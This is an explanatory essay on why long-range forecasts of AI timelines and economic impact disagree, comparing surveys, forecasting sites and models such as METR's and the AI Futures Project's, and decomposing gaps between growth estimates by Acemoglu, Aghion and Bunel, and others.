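# Reconciling Conflicting Long-Range Forecasts of AI Timelines and Impacts

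## The conflicting forecasts and their unobserved drivers

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as replacing a company's programmers or doing all office work. The central dates in forecasts from research groups, forecasting websites and academic surveys range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary even more, and the largest predicted effect is more than a hundred times the smallest.

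The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027. This is, roughly, an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a later date for a comparable milestone. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, February 2026) forecasts that AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development (R&D) in around 2032. The other figures below come from a comparison of methods in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all cognitive work at human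 level, though each source sets the threshold differently.

| Forecast and date | Method | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Trend extrapolations and a simulation model, adjusted by judgement | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose |
| METR, February 2026 | Simulation model | 99% automation of AI R&D | 2032 |
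| Metaculus and Manifold combined, as of December 2025 | Public forecasting sites | AGI | 2030 |
| GATE, a model by the research institute Epoch, as of December 2025 | Simulation of AI and the economy | AGI | 2034 |
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Questionnaire | AGI, under two definitions | 2047 and 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. Only the forecast in the first row was made after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that report led people to change their forecasts a lot. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 before the report. The academics in the last row answered in 2023. Updated forecasts would probably differ less, but the forecasters would still be reasoning in different ways from different facts.

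### From inputs to a date

A long-range forecast combines measured quantities with assumptions about how they grow and affect one another to produce a date. Revenue extrapolation is about the simplest case. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continues, revenue will rise 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, in six years. If AI counts as general once its revenue reaches that level, the forecast date is the end of 2031.

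The two starting figures are reasonably solid, but the forecast date depends at least as much on the assumptions. If revenue only tripled each year, it would reach $100 trillion nearly two years later than forecast. The group points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. It still gives the method some weight.

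Kwa's model has a longer chain. It starts with computing power (C) and human research labour (L), both of which Kwa projects forward: computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while labour doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Together they produce research, and research raises software efficiency (S), the amount of capability that a developer gets from a given quantity of computing power. In symbols, with f for the share of R&D tasks that AI can do:

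yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power add to research, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Effective compute is C times S, and as it grows, f rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so the same staff get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work, which is twice as much when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as much when it does 99%. The extra research makes S grow faster, which in turn raises f. The forecast is the date at which f passes 99%.

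The exponents are parameters, which are numbers that set the strength or speed of one effect in a model. The model's structure is the list of quantities it includes and the way each depends on the others. Two people can use the same structure and disagree about the parameters, or build different structures from the same figures.

Nobody knows the value of β, so Kwa gives it a range of 0.3 to 1 and sets ranges for the other parameters too. A computer picks one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times with new values. Together, the dates form a probability distribution, which shows how likely each date is. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after.

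A median alone can mislead. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Someone who heard only "2032" would miss the 10% chance that it arrives within about two years and the 10% chance that it takes six decades or more.

The same forecast shows why a model's output and a forecaster's overall view need separate labels. Lifland's model, run with his own parameters, had a median of late 2030. His overall median was mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it left out. In the table, the 2027 from Lifland and colleagues is an overall view, while the 2032 from METR is a model output, and Kwa says he puts little weight on the exact date.

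### Measured drivers and judged ones

A driver is any quantity that affects the outcome. Some drivers have decent public figures. Large companies publish what they spend on chips and data centres, Epoch estimates how fast computing power is growing, and anyone with access to a released model can score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR publishes time horizons for AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

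Software efficiency is harder. Researchers infer it by asking how much less computing power a newer model needed in training to match an older one's score, and the answer depends on which score they choose. The AI Futures Project, in an update of August 2026, made this point about its own models and added that treating training compute as a single number seems increasingly fraught. Kwa lists the measurement of this kind of progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines. (The other is how effective compute translates into automation of real work.)

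Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Responses to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 averaged 4. By October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

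These figures describe different models and somewhat different kinds of work, so nobody should expect them to match. They also don't establish a precise value, and having access to the company doesn't make one easy to determine. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes what Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after METR's report: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

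The level of ability at which work becomes fully automated is even harder to estimate, because no Automated Coder exists to measure. The AI Futures Project first tried to express that level as a time horizon, but later said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to express the level as uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, guesses that an Automated Coder would arrive at a 20-fold speed-up in coding, whereas the figure is 32-fold in the median case of the group's full model.

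Forecasting adoption, the speed at which people and firms take up AI, requires both measurement and judgement. Past revenue measures past adoption reasonably well, but forecasters have to judge the future rate. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project entered a current rate of five- to sevenfold in its model because it expected growth to slow soon.

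### Five sources of disagreement

Two forecasters who give different dates may disagree about any of these drivers, or they may agree on all of them and be answering different questions. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but give only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A reader who takes "AI in 2027" to mean the second milestone misreads their forecast. Forecasters may also assume different conditions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary notes implied the first, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the second. The group has since settled on the second, so someone who expects governments to intervene could accept its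 entire model and still forecast a later date.

The way to address a gap like this is to restate both forecasts for the same milestone under the same conditions and see what difference remains. New data about AI would not help, since both forecasts can be right as they stand. The choice of definition can matter a lot, as in the survey of academics, where the medians for two definitions of AGI are 69 years apart.

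Other gaps remain after translation because the forecasters have different evidence. Until METR's November report, an outsider who plotted only released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that adding the unreleased models makes that reading untenable. METR, which had seen the internal scores, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.5 to 2.8. Sharing the evidence is the obvious remedy, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence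 METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to decide how much to trust METR's conclusion without being able to redo the analysis.

Forecasters with the same evidence and the same model may still enter different parameter values. Kokotajlo's simplest forecast of the Automated Coder, in the August update, has three parameters, shown here with his median values: present coding uplift (2), the time that uplift minus one takes to double (five months), and the uplift that marks the milestone (20). Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which moves the date to late 2027. With his five-month doubling time but a starting uplift of 1.04, which he regards as something like a lower bound, the date moves to spring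 2030. This sort of disagreement is the most open to measurement. Kwa suggests repeating randomised trials of uplift over time so that researchers can estimate its rate of change as well as its level.

Differences in model structure are more fundamental, because no choice of parameter values removes them. In Kwa's model, the share of R&D tasks that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it, so human labour always slows progress a little. The AI Futures Project's model lets coding automation go beyond that limit, so at some level of capability human coders are no longer needed. It also treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as a separate ability whose improvement can cause a second acceleration. Kwa leaves research taste out and says that progress after the Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore be faster than his model predicts.

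Forecasters usually choose between model structures by testing which fits past data. Kwa doubts that this is feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025 and that automation is the main effect in question. If past data cannot distinguish two structures, a forecaster with no other reason to prefer one should keep both and accept the resulting wider distribution.

The remaining driver is prior judgement, meaning what a forecaster believed before a given piece of evidence came in, including how far to trust models at all. In response to METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. thezvi read the same report and their analysis of it, and put the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under". He had made most of his revision months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, and he worried that some people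 were now overreacting. The gap is modest, and although another reading of the report is unlikely to close it, events may. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028 with no attempt to slow development. Until then, a planner with no reason to think either is the better judge would do well to give weight to both, and so prepare for such a system in 2027 without assuming it will arrive by then.

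## Checking that forecasts answer the same question

Before asking which of two conflicting forecasts is right, a reader should check that both are about the same thing. That means comparing the forecasts on six points:

1. What the AI has to be able to do, and whether that includes physical work.
2. How reliably and how cheaply it has to do it.
3. Whether the date marks when AI could do the work or when people put it to use.
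4. What the forecaster assumed about the rest of the world, for example that no government slows development.
5. Whether the forecaster had to name a year or a probability.
6. Whether the figure is a model's output or the forecaster's overall view.

If the forecasts differ on one of these points, simple arithmetic can sometimes convert one into the terms of the other. Often it can't, and the reader can only keep in mind that some of the gap between them may come from the wording.

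### One survey, two medians

The wording of a forecasting question can matter a great deal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and others when full automation of labour would occur.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines both terms. HLMI exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

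The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or a little before it.

The instruction to ignore adoption rules out the explanation that full automation has to wait for businesses to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, does describe the milestone in this way.

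Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Rough arithmetic suggests that this can't explain much. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates survey results in which full automation reaches a probability of 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI is already above 50%. If the fear of disruption were the only difference, the full-automation group would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster that derails science by then, because 40% of 50% is 20%. It's hard to believe that many AI researchers think such a disaster is that likely.

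The other difference looks more promising. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by dropping the preliminary questions for half of the respondents.

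A newer round of the survey has the same puzzle. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, still 56 years apart. These figures come from 1,580 researchers, and only 10% of those invited replied. The survey team thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. So although 2042 is the latest figure in the series, it is almost two years older than the November 2026 forecasts.

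### Naming a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. This is the fixed-probability wording. The other half saw three future dates and gave the probability that the milestone would arrive by each one, which is the fixed-year wording. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

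| Milestone | Fixed-probability wording | Fixed-year wording |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The two columns differ, which shows that the wording affected the answers. People asked for the year when HLMI would reach a 50% chance typically gave one 20 years away, while people asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years typically said 30%. The second group's median reached 50% only at 40 years.

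Grace and colleagues got a similar result after fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 17 years (roughly 2040) with the fixed-probability wording and in 34 years (roughly 2057) with the fixed-year wording. The published median of 2047 combines the two.

Neither wording is obviously right. Grace and colleagues treat the effect as a reason to doubt the answers' accuracy, since a change in wording that seems so minor shouldn't move a considered forecast by 17 years. Simulation models don't have this problem, because they calculate a whole distribution, from which a reader can look up either the year or the probability. It is therefore better to quote both 2040 and 2057 than 2047 alone when comparing the survey with a model.

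Adamczewski goes further and combines the HLMI and full automation questions, using a different method of averaging, and gets a median of 2073. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. The combined figure is a sensible compromise between two noisy measurements if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, but it isn't a forecast of either event if they had different ones in mind.

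The form of a question can change what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected this after criticism from the blogger titotal, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to judge it rapid, would also answer 23%, so the answer can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

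### Thresholds and conditions

The reliability a forecast requires of an AI is easy to overlook because it is often a single number in the detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2030 as the median expert's date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The same forecaster should give an earlier date for the same tasks at 50% success, the rate that METR's time horizons usually use.

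The choice of success rate can also change how a forecaster reads the evidence. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its coding forecast back by 0.6 years because AI systems' time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than it had expected. The group noted that this adjustment left out the recent model Claude Opus 4.5's good performance at 50% success.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI whose resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, set quite different thresholds. Both questions date from 2020, and their choice of tests reflects that. For the "weakly general" question, a single system has to pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human), solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video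 game Montezuma's Revenge.

The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, score highly on exam questions from many subjects, and solve difficult programming problems. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware.

The model car test makes the stronger question partly a forecast about robotics. An AI that did all office work perfectly could still fail it, but a forecaster who has only cognitive work in mind would count that AI as AGI. Neither question's criteria include cost, so a system could meet the stronger set and still be too expensive to replace any workers, in which case it wouldn't be HLMI. Both questions concern a publicly announced system, so a model that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count. The gap between the two Metaculus dates therefore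 mainly reflects how much harder the stronger question's tests are, and neither date can be used as a forecast of HLMI.

Metaculus forecasters also have to allow for everything that might happen in the real world, including new laws and voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a shortage of chips or a hard research problem can still delay a milestone, but a deliberate slowdown can't. This assumption differs from the survey's "feasibility, not adoption", which defines what counts as reaching a milestone but doesn't specify how hard anyone is trying to reach it.

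To turn such a forecast into one about the real world, a reader has to account for the probability of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. The real-world probability is then 60% of 50%, or 30%.

This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is improving. That is doubtful, because alarming progress is one of the main things that might lead governments to act. The reader needs the chance of a slowdown in the cases where AI would otherwise have arrived by 2027. If that chance is 60%, the answer falls to 20%.

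### Converting a date that assumes arrival

Some forecasts give both the probability that something will happen, whether ever or before a distant deadline, and the likely date if it does. In its June 2026 update, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 (strictly, that most panelists would agree it had). The median date, assuming AGI does arrive by then, was 2050.

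It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The conversion is a single multiplication:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the unconditional probability by 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional median must be later than 2050. That median is the year by which the second part of the forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The two published figures aren't enough to work out that year.

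The conversion also changes how this forecast compares with the 2023 survey. The survey's probability for 2050 is slightly more than 50% and the panel's is about 40%, so the two groups disagree more than their headline dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2050 for AGI suggest. The survey figure is for a harder milestone, since HLMI includes physical tasks, and adjusting for that would widen the ten-point gap. The figure also assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science, and removing that assumption would narrow the gap. There isn't enough information to estimate the size of either adjustment.

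The 40% is exact for one person who gives both answers. For a panel it is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question needn't be the expert with the median answer to the other. Take three imaginary panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

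The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the panelists' own probabilities, in the last column, is 47.5%. Multiplying the medians would give the right answer if the panelist most confident that AGI would arrive also expected it soonest, the second most confident expected it second soonest, and so on. If the institute has each panelist's answers, it can avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two probabilities first and then taking the median.

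### From a model's output to an overall view

The last check is what kind of number the forecaster has published. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates several that newspapers had mixed up. The modal year is the single most likely year for a milestone, and the median can be years later if there is a long tail of late dates. A modeller can also set every parameter to its median value and run the model once, which may give a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied parameters. The last kind is the group's overall view, which it calls its "all-things-considered" forecast.

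A forecaster's overall median can differ by years from the date their group's model gives, and from the date in a single run of that model. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. His group's model gave December 2028, and a single run of one version of that model, with median parameters, gave January 2027.

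When the group published a new model that December, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared its output with the old modal year of 2027, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030. Some of these articles also reported as Kokotajlo's view a result that used Lifland's parameters.

Lifland's December 2025 forecast shows how much a forecaster's overall view can differ from a model's output. When Lifland adjusted the output, he moved his median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. Someone who used the model's output as his forecast would greatly underestimate how long he thinks the wait might be.

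Part of his reason was that he had distrusted the earlier model and given a later date than its forecast, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Readers can't apply a standard correction to other people's models, because forecasters adjust model outputs in different ways. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions, to a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland himself adjusted the other way for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His overall median for that was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of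 the wider economy. It is safest to compare a model's output only with other models' outputs, and a forecaster's overall view only with other overall views. For example, METR's 2032 is best compared with the output of Lifland's model, once both are for the same milestone.

### The disagreement that remains

After these checks, some forecasts will turn out to be closer than they looked, but many will still conflict. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. They say substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are held constant, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

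Their report isn't the most careful source. Language models drafted most of it, and the people directing and checking the work missed the mistake about full automation. But there is good independent evidence on this point.

The AI Impacts respondents who got the fixed-probability question about HLMI all had the same definition, the same assumption about science and the same form of answer. Asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% gave answers ranging from 7 to 50 years, by Adamczewski's count. They may have had different information. Kokotajlo and Lifland had much less reason to differ, since they had built a model and defined their milestones together, but in January 2026 their overall medians for AGI were December 2030 and January 2035, respectively.

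## Comparing economic impact studies input by input

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth are easier to break down into their inputs than forecasts of AI timelines, because economists usually publish the numbers they use. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen studies whose estimates run from 0.07% to 30% a year. If two studies use the same formula, a reader can compare their inputs and calculate how much of the gap comes from each. If they use different formulas, that difference also contributes to the gap.

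### The formula behind the lowest estimate

The 0.07% comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used:

TFP gain over ten years = share of the economy in exposed tasks × fraction of those tasks that firms profitably automate × average cost saving

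This is a version of Hulten's theorem. When one part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, overall productivity rises by roughly that part's share of output times the percentage saved. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

A task is exposed if AI could significantly cut the time it takes. Acemoglu estimates that exposed tasks make up 19.9% of the economy, using a study of large language models by Eloundou and colleagues. He estimates that firms would profitably automate 23% of these tasks, using a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, a field with unusually good data on costs. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6%, the share of the economy that AI affects.

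The cost saving has two parts. Acemoglu takes a 27% saving in labour costs, the average of an experiment on professional writing tasks (40%) and a study of customer service staff (14%). But labour accounts for only about 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the saving on the whole task is 57% of 27%, or 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. (A later version of the paper has a labour share of 53.5%, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.66%.)

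Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. For harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, the right answer depends on context, and it may not be clear for some time whether a given answer was correct. Allowing for these tasks lowers the 0.7% to 0.53%.

### Dividing up a tenfold gap

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times as much. The ratio between the two results is the product of the ratios between their inputs. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio.

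| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 19.9% | 60% | 3.02 | 1.10 | 49% |
| Fraction profitably automated | 23% | 50% | 2.17 | 0.78 | 34% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.48 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Ten-year TFP gain | 0.70% | 6.84% | 9.71 | 2.27 | 100% |

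(With the later labour share of 53.5% on Acemoglu's side, that row would explain about 3% of the gap and the others slightly less than they do here.)

If we change one input at a time, its measured effect depends on which study we start from. Raising exposure from 19.9% to 60% in Acemoglu's calculation adds 1.4 percentage points to the ten-year gain, while lowering it from 60% to 19.9% in Aghion and Bunel's subtracts 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 49% of the gap between the two estimates from either starting point.

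The decomposition shows which inputs to examine, but it can't show which study is right. Exposure accounts for almost half of the gap, and the two studies are partly measuring different things. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require, whereas Eloundou and colleagues looked at individual tasks. The 60% also isn't a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP would be similar, which holds if exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors.

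Another problem is that Aghion and Bunel raise all three inputs at once. The tasks that only the broader exposure measure counts are presumably ones where AI helps less, so the fraction worth automating and the average saving should both be lower for them.

They have a better case on profitability. Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% at current costs, so using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI never gets cheaper. In their estimates, the profitable fraction reaches around 50% in ten years if costs fall by about 22% a year, as computing costs had been doing, and 80% if costs halve every year. But these estimates are for computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models.

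The disagreement about labour savings is smaller. Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers gained 55.8%. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrow. For customer service, they use the 25% that staff gained after a few months instead of the 14% they gained in the first month. Their average of 55.8%, 40% and 25% is about 40%.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, by setting every input to its lowest and then its highest plausible value. On a log scale, exposure accounts for 44% of the gap between the two results and profitability for 42%, so the future cost of AI matters about as much as the share of tasks it can affect. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but they calculate it from one chosen set of values, not from a probability distribution.

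Other pairs of studies can disagree about a different input. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which is based on how people use Claude. In both, AI-capable tasks account for 18–20% of wages, and the whole gap comes from the gain per task. People probably choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, so I expect Anthropic's figure to overstate the gain on AI-capable tasks in general.

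### Levels, rates and capital

Two results need to be in the same unit before they can be compared, and even specialists get this wrong. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and an 18% forecast by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. But the 0.71% is a gain over ten years and the 18% is growth in a single year, so the annual difference is about 250-fold.

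Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035, or 0.15 points a year. This total can also be mistaken for an annual rate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) groups a Penn Wharton estimate with forecasts of roughly 1.5 points a year. If it is the same estimate, the paper overstates it by a factor of ten.

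TFP and labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) are different units too, and the difference between them is capital accumulation. When technology improves, firms find it worth buying more equipment, which raises output per worker further. If capital earns a third of all income, then:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + 1/3 × growth in capital per worker

In the long run, capital per worker tends to grow as fast as output per worker. Labour productivity growth is then 1.5 times TFP growth.

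This conversion reconciles estimates in Aghion and Bunel's paper that appear to disagree. Their formula gives 0.68 points a year. They also estimate the gain if AI matched earlier technologies, and get 0.8 points a year from the digital boom in the United States and 1.3 from electricity in Europe. Those two figures are gains in labour productivity. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.5 converts it to the same measure and gives 1.02, near the middle of that range.

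It also explains about half of the gap, on a log scale, between their 0.68 and the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023, which is again a figure for labour productivity. Timing may explain some of the rest, since the Goldman Sachs forecast covers the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI, whenever that happens.

### Sectors that affect one another

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings across the economy without tracking how savings in one sector affect others. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, uses a model in which sectors buy from one another, so a gain in one sector spreads to others. Cheaper legal work, for example, lowers costs for the banks and builders that pay for it.

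The Baumol effect works in the opposite direction. As some sectors become more productive, their prices fall, and spending can shift towards sectors that haven't improved. Suppose productivity grows by 4% a year in sectors that make up half of spending and not at all in the rest, so the average is 2%. If the improving sectors' share of spending falls to 30%, the average falls to 1.2%, even though AI helps as much as before wherever firms use it.

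With both effects included, the paper's main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Anyone who has the model can measure an effect's contribution by switching it off and taking the logarithm of the ratio between the results with and without it. The contributions may depend on the order in which the effects are switched off, because the Baumol effect is larger when the gain from AI is larger.

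The estimates have since risen. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points for highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain, and gains up to 50% smaller for several others. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) model 65 US industries and find up to 0.9 points of TFP growth. They give the Baumol effect only a minor role.

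### Why better inputs can't make growth explode

All of these estimates are far below 18% or 30%. Every input in Acemoglu's formula is a fraction, so none can exceed 100%. If AI could do every task, every firm found it profitable, and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57%, labour's whole share of costs. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.6% a year, and then the gains stop because there are no labour costs left to save. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and a more exact calculation would give a bigger gain (if costs fall by 57%, the same spending buys 2.3 times as much), but it would still be a one-off.

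Capital accumulation can keep fast growth going. Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do every task, this limit disappears, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. With A for the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machines, s for the share of output that people reinvest, and d for the share of machines that wears out each year:

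growth rate = s × A − d

As an invented example, if people reinvest 30% of output, each dollar of machines produces 80 cents a year, and 6% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 18% a year.

Korinek and Suh's 2024 model works in much this way. Tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI can do more of them as computing power grows. If there is a limit to how complex tasks get, machines eventually do them all. In the baseline scenario, this takes 20 years, growth rises roughly tenfold to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. In a faster scenario, it takes five years and output doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. So earlier automation brings the fast growth forward without making it much faster. This is consistent with the equation, which doesn't include the speed of automation.

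The paper attributes this take-off to machines replacing scarce labour, so the 18% doesn't depend on AI doing research. If "explosive" just means very fast, a model without automated research can produce explosive growth, as long as machines can replace people throughout the economy and the proceeds are reinvested. For growth to keep accelerating, A also has to keep rising.

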